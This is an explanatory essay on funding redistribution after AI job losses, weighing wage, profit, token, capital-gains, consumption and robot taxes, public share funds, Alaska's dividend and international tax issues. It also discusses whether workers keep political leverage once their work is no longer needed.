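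The industry could provide much more money in future, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If that revenue grew twelvefold again, the same tax would still raise only about $300 per adult. A tax on profit would currently raise less, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

### Who proposes what

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that governments could fund a basic income through "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". As in his company's policy framework, he meant this only for the worst case, a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour. He also suggested universal capital accounts, like the investment accounts in that framework.

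In April 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once did. The newsletter writer Weeks quotes him as proposing instead "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Compute is the computing power that runs AI. TechSpot reports that Altman had earlier imagined giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, resell or donate. An OpenAI policy paper, also from April, proposed a public wealth fund.

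According to *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026), Elon Musk wants the federal government to send cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME", which he called the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. If "high" meant today's median pay of $50,980, paying it to every adult would cost $13.8 trillion a year, or 47 percent of 2024 GDP. If AI tripled the size of the economy, the share would fall to about 16 percent. Musk's idea therefore depends on enormous growth and on the government being able to tax it.

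In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has acknowledged that basic income deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption from AI. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports both statements second-hand, and neither amounts to a plan. The government may see little urgency, because the head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear.

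American politicians have made more specific promises. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, according to a Fortune headline. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, argued that AI companies owe everyone "royalty checks" because they use everyone's ideas (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

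### Why present taxes would bring in less

Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for sharing prosperity, but governments mostly tax work. Income and payroll taxes withheld mainly from wages brought in 73 percent of US federal revenue between October 2025 and February 2026, while the corporate income tax brought in 5 percent, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026).

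An unmarried developer earning $135,980 generates roughly $42,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share. If a firm replaces the developer with $10,000 worth of AI and keeps the savings, its profit rises by about $136,000, on which it owes about $29,000 in corporate tax. The government loses around $13,000, before it pays any benefits. The loss is smaller if the developer finds another job or the firm's shareholders pay tax on dividends, and larger if the firm spends the extra profit on equipment it can deduct.

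Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that any tax on labour could raise, as a share of the economy's output. Let s be the labour share and ε the percentage by which people increase their work when take-home pay rises by one percent. The maximum is then

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar, but it also leads people to work less, and beyond some rate the government loses more than it gains. With ε at 0.5, for illustration, the limits are:

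| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

If labour's share of income fell to 30 percent, even an 87 percent tax on wages would barely pay for a government as large relative to the economy as today's. However, total wages could still rise if the economy grew enough. For example, if output tripled while labour's share halved, total wages would be 50 percent higher.

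*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a milder change in the European Union, where governments also tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger. Budget deficits still rise by nearly one percentage point of output if tax rates stay the same and health care, education and other public services keep up with demand. If governments instead freeze public services at their present real level, deficits fall by 1.5 points.

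So growth could help pay for redistribution if voters accepted public services that lagged behind their incomes. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would worsen the budget, and a basic income, which would cost many times the 1.5 points a freeze could save.

### Taxes on AI companies and AI use

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing rents, meaning profits beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If a company would have built its AI model for a 10 percent return and earns 40 percent, the government can take much of the excess without discouraging the investment. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. An investor who backed ten AI companies and made money on one may not have earned an unusually high return overall.

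If AI companies compete fiercely, their excess profits may also be small. The gains would then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and a tax on AI companies would miss most of those gains. A general profit tax would reach more of them, but during the AI boom corporate tax revenue fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A 2025 law that lets firms deduct investment immediately probably explains much of the drop.

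A token tax would charge for AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies already bill by them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls for more research on using such taxes to replace lost tax revenue from labour. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use for now, because taxing business use raises the cost of production. Exempting businesses would leave the coding agents that replace programmers untaxed.

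Taxing the AI tokens that businesses use wouldn't save many programmers' jobs either. If a firm spends $10,000 a year per developer on AI, a 50 percent tax adds $5,000, far less than a developer's salary. The tax could also lead firms to use foreign models or to run freely available ones on their own computers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports an objection from the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey that the tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive while creating a system to monitor AI use.

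### Taxing capital gains or spending

A higher capital gains tax would tax people whose AI shares have risen, but only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $11 billion can borrow against them without paying tax on the gain, and under American law no one ever owes income tax on that gain if the founder dies before selling. A higher rate also encourages people to delay selling. If investors sell shares with $100 billion of gains at a 20 percent rate, but only $50 billion at 40 percent, doubling the rate raises no extra revenue. Most foreign investors and pension funds don't pay the tax.

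Korinek and Lockwood consider consumption taxes the best main source of revenue if labour becomes less important. These taxes apply to wealth when people spend it, wherever it came from, and don't penalise saving. Since Americans consume about two-thirds of GDP, a 17 percent tax on all consumption would cover the gross cost of the basic income.

The people who need the payment would also pay this tax. If prices rose by the full 17 percent, $12,000 would buy what about $10,300 buys now. Displaced developers living on savings would pay the tax, while a billionaire who reinvests every dollar would pay nothing until he spends the money. Poor people would still receive much more than they paid in tax, because they would get the same payment as everyone else but spend much less than richer people.

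### Taxes meant to slow automation

Some economists would tax automation, mainly to give workers time to adjust. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled workers who choose an occupation when young and can't change it later. They found that a government should tax robots while workers already in routine jobs are still working, then drop the tax once they retire, because younger people can choose other occupations. For programmers, this supports a temporary tax to protect people in mid-career. The tax would help graduates less, unless they too are already committed to programming.

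*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) uses evidence on how industrial robots affect wages at different income levels to estimate that the best tax on robots would be between 1 and 3.7 percent of their value. It also shows that the best tax might fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. AI may affect wages quite differently from robots, but a 3.7 percent tax on $10,000 worth of AI would be $370, too little to change many firms' decisions or fund much redistribution.

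Beraja and Zorzi make a stronger case for slowing automation in *Inefficient Automation*. Displaced workers take time to find new careers and often can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms don't take this hardship into account, so they automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. The argument applies more to a young developer with student debt than to one with large savings.

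*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that a firm that dismisses workers keeps the savings, but when those workers spend less, other firms bear most of the lost sales. This effect is real, but customers who pay less for software will spend more on other things, and central banks can cut interest rates if total spending falls.

With all these taxes, it would be hard for tax officials to tell which uses of a coding agent are automation, because the same agent can replace one developer and help another do more.

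### Funds that own shares

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies, or in companies generally, and pay the returns to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood like this because it works as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, the shares should pay well when wages and the tax revenue from them are falling. If AI has less effect than expected, the fund will earn less, but people will need less help.

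If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, it would need about $6.7 trillion to give every adult $1,000 a year, and $81 trillion to give them $12,000. All listed American companies together were worth around $70 trillion at the end of 2025. A 10 percent stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would provide about $15 per adult per year.

A government that buys shares at the market price pays for the growth that investors already expect. If it borrows the money, it gains only when the shares earn more than the interest. Some proposals would avoid this by requiring companies to pay a tax in new shares, which would make existing investors poorer. A government that owns part of an AI company may also hesitate to regulate it strictly, because a fall in the share price would cut the dividend.

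Another weakness of Altman's alternative, giving people computing power, is that its resale value would fall with the price of AI. If that price falls by 90 percent, a share that someone could once resell for $1,000 will fetch $100. The share will do as much computing as before, but selling it will cover much less of the owner's rent and other living costs.

### Objections from right and left

Bandoch and Corinth object to a basic income's effects on work and prices, and also argue that it could cost trillions a year and make people dependent on the government. They prefer work incentives, training and apprenticeships. They are right about the gross cost. Whether a basic income would cause inflation depends on how the government funds it. Payments funded by taxes mostly move spending from one group to another, though poorer people tend to spend more of what they get. Payments funded by borrowing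 add to total spending.

By that standard, one of the riskiest recent proposals was President Trump's September 2026 promise to give every adult citizen $5,000 if Republicans won the midterm elections. The payments could have added over $1.2 trillion to the deficit, according to *Trump's $5,000 dividend proposal could add $1.2T to federal deficit, analysts say* (Revell, 2026), but Republicans lost control of Congress.

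Critics on the left also worry about dependence, but on companies. Weeks argues that private schemes, such as credits for computing power, could leave people relying on a corporation's favour instead of their rights as citizens, and that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. Mureithi supports basic income but says it doesn't settle who owns and controls AI, or replace public services and protection at work. Someone who gets $1,000 a month and has no job can't go on strike if the payment shrinks. Shares would be harder to cancel than payments, but a person with a few thousand dollars' worth in an AI company would have no real influence over it.

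### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska shows how a public fund can last while the payment from it shrinks. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a fund and bar politicians from spending the principal. The fund now holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the state has paid a dividend every year since 1982.

For decades Alaska calculated its dividend by a formula. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money in 2016, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Legislators have since set the amount each year, and the dividend competes with schools and other services for money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices have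 more than tripled between the two.

An AI fund could face the same pressure. If automation reduces revenue from wage taxes, politicians will want to spend the fund's income on hospitals and pensions when displaced workers most need their dividends. Spending it on hospitals may help poor people more than dividends would. But because politicians can redirect the money, government ownership of the assets doesn't guarantee anyone an income.

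### Which payments survive?

The United States briefly paid most families with children a form of guaranteed income. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 to as much as $3,600 per child, extended the full amount to parents with little or no income, and paid half of it in monthly instalments from July to December. Child poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2 percent that year. Congress then let the increase expire, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, though the end of other pandemic aid also contributed.

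The expanded child tax credit payments of 2021 reached the families of more than 60 million children, but Congress let them expire. Republicans opposed an extension, and so did Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote his party needed. Congress kept the older credit, which gives little or nothing to parents without earnings, and raised it to $2,200 per child in 2025. This is a bad sign for people whom AI leaves without work, because American politicians have been more willing to support parents who have jobs.

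Social Security, the federal pension, is the best counterexample. It has paid monthly benefits since 1940 and costs far more than the child payments did. Workers feel they have earned it through their contributions, and Congress doesn't have to vote each year to continue it. Most of the 65 million Americans over 64 either get it or soon will, and older people vote in large numbers. A basic income could gain similar support if it lasted long enough for people to plan around it.

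A scheme for programmers alone would have far fewer defenders than universal payments, since software developers are about 0.6 percent of American adults. Developers also earn more than most of the taxpayers who would fund the scheme. But the gross cost of universal payments would be about 14 times the total pay of all developers. Even a cheap programme with good results can lapse, as assistance for workers displaced by trade did.

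Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds reason for optimism in past economic upheavals, which led governments to invent the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax, though sometimes belatedly. Help came too late for most of Britain's handloom weavers, who had left the trade or died before the country built a welfare state.

### Do people keep their power if nobody needs their work?

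Governments created many of those institutions when they needed workers. Strikes could stop factories, armies needed millions of soldiers, and taxes depended on people having jobs. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove workers' leverage. They compare such a future to countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers can prosper without an educated or contented population and so have less reason to invest in their people.

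Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it used the money to build one of the world's largest public funds. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil weakens democracy or merely tends to occur in countries with other problems. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they get a large share of public spending even though they can't strike. They can vote, and nearly everyone expects to become a pensioner.

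Losing programming jobs alone wouldn't take away the public's leverage, because governments and firms would still need nearly everyone else. The argument that the public would lose its leverage is much stronger if machines can do most work, including policing and fighting. Votes would then matter only if powerful people kept respecting elections, and they would have little to lose economically if they stopped. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, sees plenty of ways to share AI's gains but asks where the political will would come from. Part of his answer, like Martin Ford's argument for basic income, is that companies need customers with money. But AI companies could also sell to each other, to governments and to the rich.

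If workers' leverage does decline, it makes sense to pass permanent laws or distribute shares early, while workers can still demand them. But nobody yet knows how many people will need help, and taxes set too high now could slow the growth that would fund that help.

### Gains in one country, losses in another

Automation can take jobs in one country and create taxable profits in another. Suppose a German firm replaces a programmer who costs €80,000 a year with an American AI system that costs €10,000. Germany loses the taxes on the programmer's pay, but the firm and its customers keep the €70,000 in savings, which Germany can tax. If the AI costs €60,000, they keep only €20,000. Countries that import AI therefore benefit from competition between suppliers, which keeps the price low.

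Bastani and colleagues found that their more hopeful result can reverse if foreigners own the additional machines and software. European deficits then rise even when governments freeze public services, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay tax on it there too.

Governments can charge value added tax on AI that foreign companies sell to their residents, but business customers can normally claim it back. Several European countries also tax the revenue of large digital companies. The United States has threatened tariffs in response, and Canada dropped its digital tax in 2025 under American pressure. An international agreement sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies' profits, but in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

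Help for Indian programmers who lose American clients would probably have to come from abroad. Foreign aid, the main way rich countries send public money to poorer ones, came to about $212 billion in 2024. That was 0.33 percent of the donors' national income, less than half of the 0.7 percent target the United Nations set in 1970. The gross cost of a $12,000 basic income for Americans alone would be 15 times as high as that year's aid.

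AI companies could share some of their gains abroad without waiting for voters to support it. Korinek and Lockwood discuss windfall clauses, in which a company commits in advance to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. The money could go to any country, but the commitment is voluntary. Shareholders would have the strongest reason to fight it when the profits became large enough to matter.
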